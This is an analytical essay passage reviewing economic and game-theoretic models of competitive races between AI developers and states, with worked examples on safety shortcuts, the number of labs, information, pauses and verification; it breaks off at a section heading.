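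Averaged over all possible capabilities, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e. If μ is at least e, the probability is that expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). The table applies the formulas to several cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
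| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 54% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

These figures are useful for comparing one race with another, but they are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real developers.

Low enmity (e) no longer removes the danger once teams know something about their capabilities. Five teams at e = 0.2 face no risk when they know nothing, but a 54% risk when each knows its own capability. Information has less effect on the trade-off between enmity and the number of teams. With μ = 1, for five teams to be as safe as two teams at e = 1, enmity has to fall to 0.4 if they know nothing, to about 0.38 if each knows only its own capability, and to about 0.49 if they know everyone's.

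The one exception is that additional rivals can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability. If e is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of five is rarely weak. When μ is 1, almost every team takes risks, so going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%, as usual. At this level of enmity, extra teams start to reduce the risk when μ reaches about 3.8. More hostile teams keep taking risks at higher values of μ. When e is 1 and μ is 5, the risk still rises from 5% with two teams to 17% with five.

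The exception also disappears if the teams know everyone's capabilities, because the gap between the best two teams tends to be smaller when there are more teams. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they have to guess how capable their rivals' unreleased models are.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude from these results that information generally makes the race more dangerous. For five teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, and 22% if they know everyone's. But even in the model, knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is for the same five teams at e = 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

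### When the stronger team can lose

The conclusion about information depends on the strong assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, compares this to a cliff, because a team just behind the leader can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. Almost any team would accept that trade.

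If a shortcut's only benefit is a higher chance of winning, a team has to compare the percentage increase in that chance with the percentage decrease in its system's chance of being safe. Suppose a shortcut makes the system 10% less likely to be safe than it is now, and the rival is equally careful. By the rule the post derives, the shortcut is worth taking at e = 1 if it makes the team more than 10% likelier to win than it is now. At e = 0.4, it has to make the team more than 25% likelier to win.

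By the same rule, a team that thinks its rival is careless behaves as if it were more hostile to that rival. If it thinks the rival's system is only half as likely to be safe, a team with an enmity of 0.4 behaves as if its enmity were 0.7, and accepts the shortcut for an increase of just over 14%. Politicians who describe Chinese developers as reckless, accurately or not, therefore add to the pressure to cut corners, much as they do by describing them as hostile.

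Emery-Xu and colleagues rebuilt the 2013 model for two competing states, so that the higher score no longer guarantees a win. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had released an earlier version of their paper as *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In the new model, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + 2.718⁻ᵐᵈ), where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever the scores. With a lead of 0.2, the higher-scoring state wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, its win becomes certain, as in the 2013 model.

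More decisive races are usually more dangerous because the same shortcut increases the chance of winning by more. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. In an example with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the race is more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own if m is above 6, and safer if m is below 6. At m = 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

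The threshold of 6 applies only to that example. By the 2013 formulas, the two kinds of race are almost equally risky at those values of e and μ, at about 49.5% each, so a small change could reverse their order. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, two teams that know both capabilities face more than three times the risk of two teams that know only their own. Such a large difference might reverse only if the race were much less decisive. The general result that better information can reduce the danger as well as increase it is more secure.

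Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive if the new technology improves on an existing one, and less decisive if researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Frontier developers seem to be in both situations, since they train larger versions of familiar models and also search for new training methods.

States' beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk so much that the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb. It spent far more on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded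 excitement about rapid, certain progress can increase risk. They gave the 2023 excitement about language models as an example, but that excitement has turned out to be better founded than they thought.

They also use the Cold War to show the two effects of information. Secrecy encouraged a missile race even though the two states were far apart. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In the same period, openness encouraged a race to launch satellites, in which the two states were close. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in full view of the world, and the United States launched its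 own four months later.

The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead. Mistaken fears may start a race, but they do not explain why it continues once the facts are known. The early fears still resemble Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", since in both cases Americans feared a programme they could not see.

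### One round and one winner

The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), says its findings are useful guidance only if they hold in more realistic models. The original model assumes, for example, that every team considers a disaster equally bad. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy takes less care when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's shortcuts with its own. This result would support the view that a race with China is especially dangerous, but the assumption behind it rests on evidence that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war, which may have little bearing on AI developers.

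The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so they cannot reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one. Real developers release new models every few months and can change their policies each time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows for such responses. In its model, equally advanced firms both pause while their systems are not too far beyond what safety research can handle, but race once their systems are well beyond it.

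The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is harder to defend, because several companies already offer powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. Each competitor then has less reason to be careful, because its rival's carelessness can cause a disaster even if the rival loses. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, the risk rises from 50% to 75% if the precautions of winner and loser matter equally. This example assumes two states with e = 1 and μ = 1 that know nothing about their capabilities, in a race that the higher score always wins.

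Extra rivals can make the race more or less dangerous depending on how disasters happen. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every competitor brings a product to market and that the most reckless one determines the risk for everyone. Two competitors are then the most dangerous number, as long as winning is worth little compared with avoiding a catastrophe. With more competitors, a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins, so a competitor gains less from a shortcut. A competitor that expects to lose also can't regard its own carelessness as harmless. In the 2013 model it could, so extra rivals made a competitor's own shortcut less likely to cause a disaster.

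## What more developers do to speed and safety

A company that puts more of its engineers and chips into reaching AGI sooner has fewer left for making it safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that face this choice. In the model, a company is more likely to reach AGI first if it spends more on speed. Spending on safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe, which would harm every company, including those that lost the race.

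### Splitting the same resources among more firms

Fragmentation here means that more firms share the same total resources. In the model, fragmentation shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Suppose one firm with 100 engineers would assign 40 to speed and 60 to safety. Five firms with 20 engineers each might assign 12 each to speed, for a total of 60, leaving 40 for safety.

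A developer risks more by being cautious when it has rivals. A sole developer that spends an extra month on testing loses a month of profit. One of five equal firms that does the same may also lose the race. It also has less reason to work on safety, because a rival's system will probably arrive first.

The 2013 race model usually gives the same result. Polborn's own 2025 model does not, because in it the most reckless competitor determines the risk for everyone, regardless of who reaches AGI first.

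### Racing at an expected loss

As firms join the race and the winner's system becomes less safe, reaching AGI is worth less. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, the number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it. Firms still race when the market is larger than this.

Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe costs it 200, and it gets nothing if no one builds AGI. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, winning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40. If the chance is 40%, winning is worth −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival continues faces the same 40% chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so dropping out is worth −80. Firms still race "[b]ecause other firms are racing," as Dziuda puts it in UChicago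 Harris's (2026) account of the work.

This could explain why some executives warn about AGI while spending billions to build it, and why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm can benefit each of them, even if each cares only about itself. Such requests are therefore weak evidence of either public spirit or a plot against smaller competitors.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms or nations deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, however bad the catastrophe would be. This holds if the leader and the followers would suffer equally and no competitor can reduce the danger by waiting. If a competitor can make a catastrophe less likely by delaying, as in the 2013 model, a worse catastrophe is a reason to slow down.

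The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it increases risk only when the number of firms is above the critical market size. Below that size, UChicago Harris explains, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. The AI Action Plan's push for data centres could therefore reduce the risk from each AGI project in a concentrated industry and increase it in a crowded one.

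Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The fear of losing a global race may instead push governments to encourage more competitors. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note that competition authorities have published many reports on AI without examining how competition affects safety. One possible reason they give is that the authorities want to lower barriers to entry so that their countries keep up.

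### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the pressure to hurry. The model covers a dangerous stretch of AI development, from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Several identical laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to research into more capable models. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

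The risk of catastrophe, meaning a loss of control over AI, grows with capability and shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A laboratory that slows down knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes everyone safer.

Laboratories delay less than they would jointly like, for two reasons. The first, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the business of all of them, so a laboratory that speeds up bears only part of the harm it risks. The second is that the laboratories compete for a commercial prize, which each is more likely to win if it arrives early. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.718^κ, where κ measures how much being early matters. Gan sets κ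 at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals then wins 55% of the time, so the contest is far from winner-takes-all.

Suppose N equal laboratories compete and one considers finishing a month earlier. Let V be the hazard added if they all finished a month earlier. (An extra 1% of hazard lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by about 1%.) Each laboratory accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so one that hurries alone adds V/N.

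In return it gains r, the benefit of getting its money a month sooner, and a better chance of the prize. Its chance starts at 1/N and rises by κ(N − 1)/N². If the prize makes up a share π of everything the laboratories have at stake, this raises the laboratory's expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N. It stops speeding up when the cost and the gain are equal:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

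V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A laboratory accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by more than the right-hand side. With three laboratories, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, that threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule delayed all the laboratories together, their odds of winning would stay the same and the decision would take the full hazard into account, so the threshold would be only r, or 0.25%. A month's delay that cut the hazard by 5% would therefore be well worth it to the three laboratories as a group, but none of them would accept it alone.

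### Two, three and four laboratories

The hurdle rises as more laboratories join, even though π falls because each new laboratory adds a business that it keeps whether or not it wins. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times as much as one laboratory's business, so π is 0.6 with two laboratories, 0.5 with three and 0.43 with four.

| Case | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
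|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories, common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three laboratories are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, assumed the 50%, and chose the κ that would make three laboratories settle at these figures. The model's own results are the differences between this case and the others. Gan stresses that the model describes a scenario and does not estimate anyone's real risk.

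The differences also depend on the inputs. If the probability of catastrophe with three racing laboratories is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The hurdle for a racing laboratory is then about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, down from 33 times. When the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three laboratories settle at 50%.

The jump to 95% with a fourth laboratory also looks exaggerated. That is the maximum the model allows, and it leaves nothing for customers. A real company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, but the laboratories in Gan's model care only about what they will own at the end. The effect on risk is smaller, because nearly doubling the research effort shortens the period by less than four months.

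The contest and the hazard externality do much more damage together than separately. Without the contest, the three laboratories would spend 0.33% on research. If each instead competed for the prize but counted all the hazard from its own work, they would spend 3.1% and face a 33% risk. The two forces compound because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize. This makes it hard to say how much of the risk comes from the contest. Gan attributes between 39% and 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule to it, depending on which force one removes first.

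These results assume that delay makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only prolong the exposure, so racing laboratories would not do it and a common rule would not require it. The common rule in the table is also close to a complete halt for nearly six years. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule has the laboratories spend 7.7% on research and leaves a risk of 47%, achieving well under half of the full benefit.

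### If each new laboratory adds its own danger

Gan's main version oddly assumes that the total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many laboratories there are, so when a fourth one joins, the work of the other three becomes less dangerous. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but in reality a new company does not make existing systems easier to control.

In another version, each laboratory adds the same hazard and counts a third of the hazard from its own work, regardless of how many rivals it has. The hurdle is highest with three laboratories and falls after that, because each laboratory's chance of winning the prize shrinks as more join. By Gan's formula, laboratories would spend about 35% on research with two laboratories in the race, 50% with three, 44% with four and 35% with five.

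Five laboratories therefore work at the same pace as two but produce two and a half times the hazard. The probability of catastrophe rises from about 56% with two laboratories to 75% with three, 83% with four and 87% with five. Whether new rivals make each developer more reckless depends on how the hazard is counted. Total risk rises either way in these cases, though Gan does not show that it always does.

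The two models also treat resources differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the firms, while Gan gives each laboratory its own computing power. A start-up that bids for scarce chips and hires engineers from OpenAI resembles the first case, while a Chinese developer that trains on domestically made chips is closer to the second.

### Where competition encourages care

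Competition helps prevent some kinds of harm. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers companies that use the same AI model and compete for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. Mistakes cost an agency money and weaken it against its rivals, so competing agencies generally spend more on preventing them than would be best for their joint profits. The model's supplier may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, where the harm does not fall mainly on the company that made the mistake.

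Competitors may also wait for each other. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can release a system now or test it privately first. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, but its rival learns from the release whether such systems are safe. When the systems are fairly likely to be safe, both firms may rush. When the risk is higher, each may hold back in the hope that the other goes first, and when it is higher still, neither releases early.

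The more alike the systems are, the more one firm learns from the other's release. But similarity also makes the firms more likely to rush, because it raises the chance that both systems are safe and that there will be a market to compete for. Waiting for the other firm to release first makes sense only if a firm can withdraw a faulty system after the first accident, which the model assumes. The model therefore offers little reassurance about a system that its makers could no longer control.

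### Publishing every finding at once

In Gan's model, the race would end without any rule on speed if every laboratory published all its findings about capabilities as soon as it made them. Each discovery would then move all the laboratories forward together, so none could get ahead.

Sharing everything would also remove the hazard externality. A laboratory that works in secret and speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. If three laboratories share everything, each one's research is only a third of the common effort, so the same extra work brings its own arrival forward by a third as much. Each laboratory then weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the hazard, and the laboratories slow to an average research share of 0.06%, the same as under a common rule.

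Real open-weight releases are far from this. Developers publish a finished model, but not necessarily the methods and data behind it, and they do so some time after making the discoveries. Any delay gives the developer a head start. With Gan's κ, a three-month head start would raise its odds against a rival by about 25%. The leading American developers also keep their best models closed, while most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are months behind. The leaders can learn from what these companies publish, but this does not remove their advantage.

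Sharing findings is harder when the rivals are foreign. If American laboratories shared only with each other, the contest among them would end but the one with China would continue. Publishing to the whole world would end the contest for everyone who could use the findings, but Chinese laboratories could then use American discoveries without publishing their own. A government that sees AI as a race to beat China would be unlikely to accept that. Worldwide publication would also help criminals and hostile states misuse AI, a risk that Gan's hazard leaves out because it covers only loss of control.

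### What one careful laboratory achieves

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. In Gan's model, a laboratory might gain little by resisting this pressure. The table shows the case where one of three laboratories limits its research and the other two respond in their own best interest.

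| Research share of the careful laboratory | Research share of its two rivals | Risk if only one slows | Risk if a rule binds all three to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of what the common rule would. Most of this effect comes directly from that laboratory's own work, since its rivals slow only moderately.

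Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to more safety should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small amount of restraint depends on the number of laboratories, because a laboratory gains most from speed when its chance of winning is close to 50%. Two equal rivals each have a 50% chance, so if one slows down, the other's chance rises above 50% and it has less reason to hurry. Five equal rivals each have a 20% chance, so if one slows down, the others move closer to 50% and have more reason to hurry, unless the prize is very large.

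With N laboratories, rivals slow down exactly when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each laboratory keeps anyway. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three and 15 for five. Gan's prize is worth exactly three times that business, so three laboratories do not respond to small changes, and five would tend to speed up.

In Gan's model, each laboratory sets its research share once, so none can make slowing down conditional on the others slowing too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can keep adjusting their choices. If the risk is high enough, mutual restraint can last without any rule, and a permanent race cannot. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a cheater can get further ahead before the other firm notices.

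### Holding back only China

Gan's calculation does not depend on where the laboratories are. Suppose that two of the three are American and one is Chinese, and that policy slows some of them to a research share of 0.06%. If only the Chinese laboratory slows, the risk is 57%, as in the last row of the table above. Gan does not report the risk if only the two American laboratories slow, but the same formulas give an approximate answer. They also give the chance that an American laboratory wins the prize and no catastrophe happens.

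| Who slows to 0.06% | Research share of the others | Probability of catastrophe | American laboratory wins, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% | 17% |
| The Chinese laboratory | 35% | 57% | 42% |
| Both American laboratories | about 4% | about 17% | about 12% |
| All three | – | 6% | 63% |

A policy aimed only at China leaves the two American laboratories racing each other, and most of the risk remains. Their rivalry may be fierce. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose and writes that Altman, Amodei and Musk each believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. Cowen would like all the American companies to finish roughly level so that the market stays competitive. Neither model includes the benefits of that competition, such as lower prices or less power in the hands of one company.

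The third row, in which only the American laboratories slow down, lends some support to those who worry about China. Catastrophe becomes much less likely, because a lone Chinese laboratory has no close rival behind it and so has room to slow down. But that laboratory wins about 85% of the time, so someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe should prefer even the unrestrained race. The fall in risk also depends on China having only one laboratory in the race, when in fact it has several strong developers. Two of them free to race each other would behave much like the two American ones in the second row.

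Even for that person, slowing all three is the best of the four policies in this scenario. If AI were much less dangerous but a head start just as valuable, who wins would matter more than how carefully they work, and holding back China alone might be the best policy.

The United States could also hold back China and slow its own developers at the same time. If export controls slowed Chinese laboratories enough and a US law slowed American ones, the result would resemble the last row, even without an agreement with Beijing. Despite the controls, the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. The United States has no binding limit on how fast its own companies develop AI, and the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 does not mention speed.

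## Leads, laggards and trust between two racers

The two-country framing assumes that only the United States and China have a realistic chance of winning. Even if that is right, their race could be fairly safe or very dangerous, depending on how far apart they are and what each expects the other to do. Advocates of a large American lead argue that the country in front can be careful without falling behind, but the country behind may take more risks as its chances get worse.

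### When the country behind gambles

The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a technology that could give one of them a lasting military or political advantage. Power and safety often conflict in such races. President Eisenhower, for example, allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made an invasion easier to stop, but also an unintended nuclear war more likely.

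In the model, a state's knowledge of the technology has three levels, and in each round it has a fixed chance of moving up one. At level 1 it can wait or deploy a basic version. At level 2 it can also deploy an advanced version, and the basic version is safer because the state understands it better. At level 3 it has mastered the technology and wins without risk. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, a number below 1 that represents its enmity towards the winner.

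The table gives an invented example that follows these rules.

| Deployment | Wins | Causes a disaster | Changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version, level 1 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Basic version, level 2 | 28% | 2% | 70% |
| Advanced version, level 2 | 29% | 20% | 51% |

A laggard at level 1 that is sure to lose if it waits will deploy if enmity, e, is high enough. Deploying gives it a 10% chance of victory, which would save it from a loss of e, and a 20% chance of disaster, which would be worse than defeat by only 1 − e. If e is 0.9, the expected benefit is 0.09 (10% of 0.9) and the expected harm is 0.02 (20% of 0.1), so the laggard deploys. If e is 0.5, the benefit is 0.05 and the harm is 0.10, so it waits. A weaker laggard with only a 1% chance of victory would wait even at e = 0.9, because the benefit would be 0.009, less than the harm of 0.02.

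Now suppose the laggard reaches level 2 and has an even chance of winning if both states wait. At either level of enmity, it does best to deploy the basic version, which carries a 2% risk of disaster. Catching up therefore reduces the risk of each round from 20% to 2% if the laggard is hostile, and raises it from zero to 2% if the laggard is less hostile.

The full model gives the same pattern over a wide range of cases. The race is safer with one state well behind if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, but safer with the two level if enmity is high and the laggard is capable. A leader facing a reckless laggard may also take more risk, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

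This differs from the 2013 race model, where a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can take more care as its lead grows and still win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard always has some chance of finishing first. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players also took more risks when they were behind.

The best Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind the best American ones in general ability, so China looks more like a capable laggard than a weak one. If so, the danger of an American lead depends mostly on how bad each government thinks the other's victory would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who applied the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" to AI might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. The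 slogan implies an enmity above 1, which the model excludes. In the example, the expected loss from gambling falls to zero at e = 1, so any chance of victory is enough to make the gamble worthwhile.

Enmity is also the only factor in the model that never makes the race safer when it increases. Third countries might reduce the danger by helping a reckless laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of both ideas and think reducing enmity may work better. They calculate risk for the safest stable outcome the two states could reach, so a real race with the same features could be more dangerous.

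### Safer technology and riskier use

Making a technology safer can lead states to use it more dangerously, an effect called risk compensation. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and each state considers deploying the most powerful version it can build. If each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use only the safer version.

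Research that cuts the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% raises the total risk, because the states start making attempts they had avoided. Further improvements do reduce it, since the states are already using their most powerful versions and cannot respond by becoming more reckless.

Fully autonomous weapons may be a real case in which a modest safety improvement might persuade governments to deploy a technology while it is still dangerous. Major military powers have held back from these weapons, partly for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings would reduce the risk substantially.

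The more hostile states are to each other, the more willing they are to deploy dangerous AI systems anyway, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk. Sharing safety research is therefore least likely to backfire in a hostile race between two countries, although governments are probably also least willing to share it in that situation.

### Using a lead to pause

A state that is ahead could also use its lead to pause. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can each race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win, and its win carries no risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and on the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and includes hostility between the states.

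The table applies their formulas to two states that are level, and to a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. It assumes that the technology is fairly predictable, as in one of their examples. The last four columns show how bad a catastrophe has to be for each outcome to occur.

| Position | Winner's advantage | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
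|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | below 1.6 | – | 1.6–8.9 | above 8.9 |
| One leads | 1 | below 1.4 | 1.4–3.6 | – | above 3.6 |
| Level | 0.7 | below 0.8 | – | 0.8–5.9 | above 5.9 |
| One leads | 0.7 | below 0.6 | 0.6–2.2 | – | above 2.2 |

Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. Two evenly matched rivals could then agree to pause, and neither would want to break the agreement. If one is clearly ahead, the agreement fails. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

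If a catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good, a pause is more secure when one rival has a lead. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too. Evenly matched rivals might still race, because each would race if it expected the other to. A lead can therefore make mutual trust unnecessary, but only if the laggard also fears a catastrophe enough. Less hostility makes a pause possible at lower levels of fear, whether or not the rivals are evenly matched.

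The size of the gap also matters when the leader can offer the laggard something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither very large nor very small.

A pause does little good if waiting does not make AI safer, as in the "suicide region" of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That paper contrasts its AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a state that holds fire is safe as long as its rival fears retaliation, so the prospect of a more destructive war gives both states more reason to hold fire.

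*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence, with human survival at stake, would rather pause than race if its rival paused too. On that view, the main obstacle is trust, as in the second of the two simple games at the start. The two papers disagree mainly about how much safety researchers could learn in the time gained, and how long rivals could hold to a pause.

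### Restraint without a treaty

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any time, from full speed to a complete halt. Safety research advances at a steady rate, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it passes that limit, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

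Suppose a firm's profit grows by 20% a year when it develops at full speed and falls by 10% a year when its rival does. Suppose also that safety research moves half as fast as a firm at full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safety limit, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. Each firm then gains 10% from its own extra progress and loses 5% from its rival's, for a net gain of 5% a year. Both firms are therefore better off racing than keeping to the limit if the risk of disaster beyond it is below 5% a year.

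A leader whose rival will race regardless can still slow down to the limit for a time. It then gives up half of the 20% a year it gains from its own progress, or 10% a year, and avoids the risk for as long as it stays in front, so it slows down only if the risk is above 10% a year. The two thresholds are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research compared with full speed, α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's.

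Below 5%, the firms race. Above 10%, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. Between 5% and 10%, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level is better off if the rival then slows down too. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than it would have by racing from the start.

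Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%, because firms would give up less by staying within the limit. Risk compensation does not undo this benefit, because safety research here lets firms advance without danger, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' example it only reduces the danger of a risky attempt.

More intense rivalry widens the range of risk over which expectations matter. If the rival's progress cost a firm 18% a year instead of 10%, the lower threshold would fall from 5% to 1% and the upper one would stay at 10%. Firms that mostly take profit from each other gain little by racing together, so they can sustain restraint at lower levels of risk. But permanent racing would also remain stable up to 10%.

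When one firm is ahead, the two can show restraint only if the leader lets the other catch up. The laggard develops at full speed while the leader halts or keeps to the safety limit until they are level. The leader will do this only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise it would have to wait too long, in danger and without growth, so it prefers to race. If the American government defines success as staying ahead of China, it rules out this solution even when the leader would gain from it.

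### Progress that a rival cannot see

In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, after a fixed delay. Each firm keeps to the safety limit until it discovers a breach, then races forever. The longer the delay, the more tempting it is to cheat.

The longest delay that restraint can survive depends on the danger. The table continues the earlier example, in which firms discount future profits by 20% a year. It assumes the risk is the same at any distance beyond the safety limit.

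| Risk of disaster beyond the limit | Longest delay at which restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% a year | 8 months |
| 6% a year | 17 months |
| 7% a year | 39 months |
| 10% a year or more | Any |

Racing is also stable in every row of this version, so a short delay makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, follow their unreleased work. This would be harder for two governments, since each would have to trust the evaluator's reports on the other's laboratories.

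The model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is released. That is doubtful for AI, because a developer can use an unreleased system in its own research and could lose control of it while doing so. Hidden progress may therefore be harder to police and more dangerous than the delays in the table suggest.

### Would the rival ever stop?

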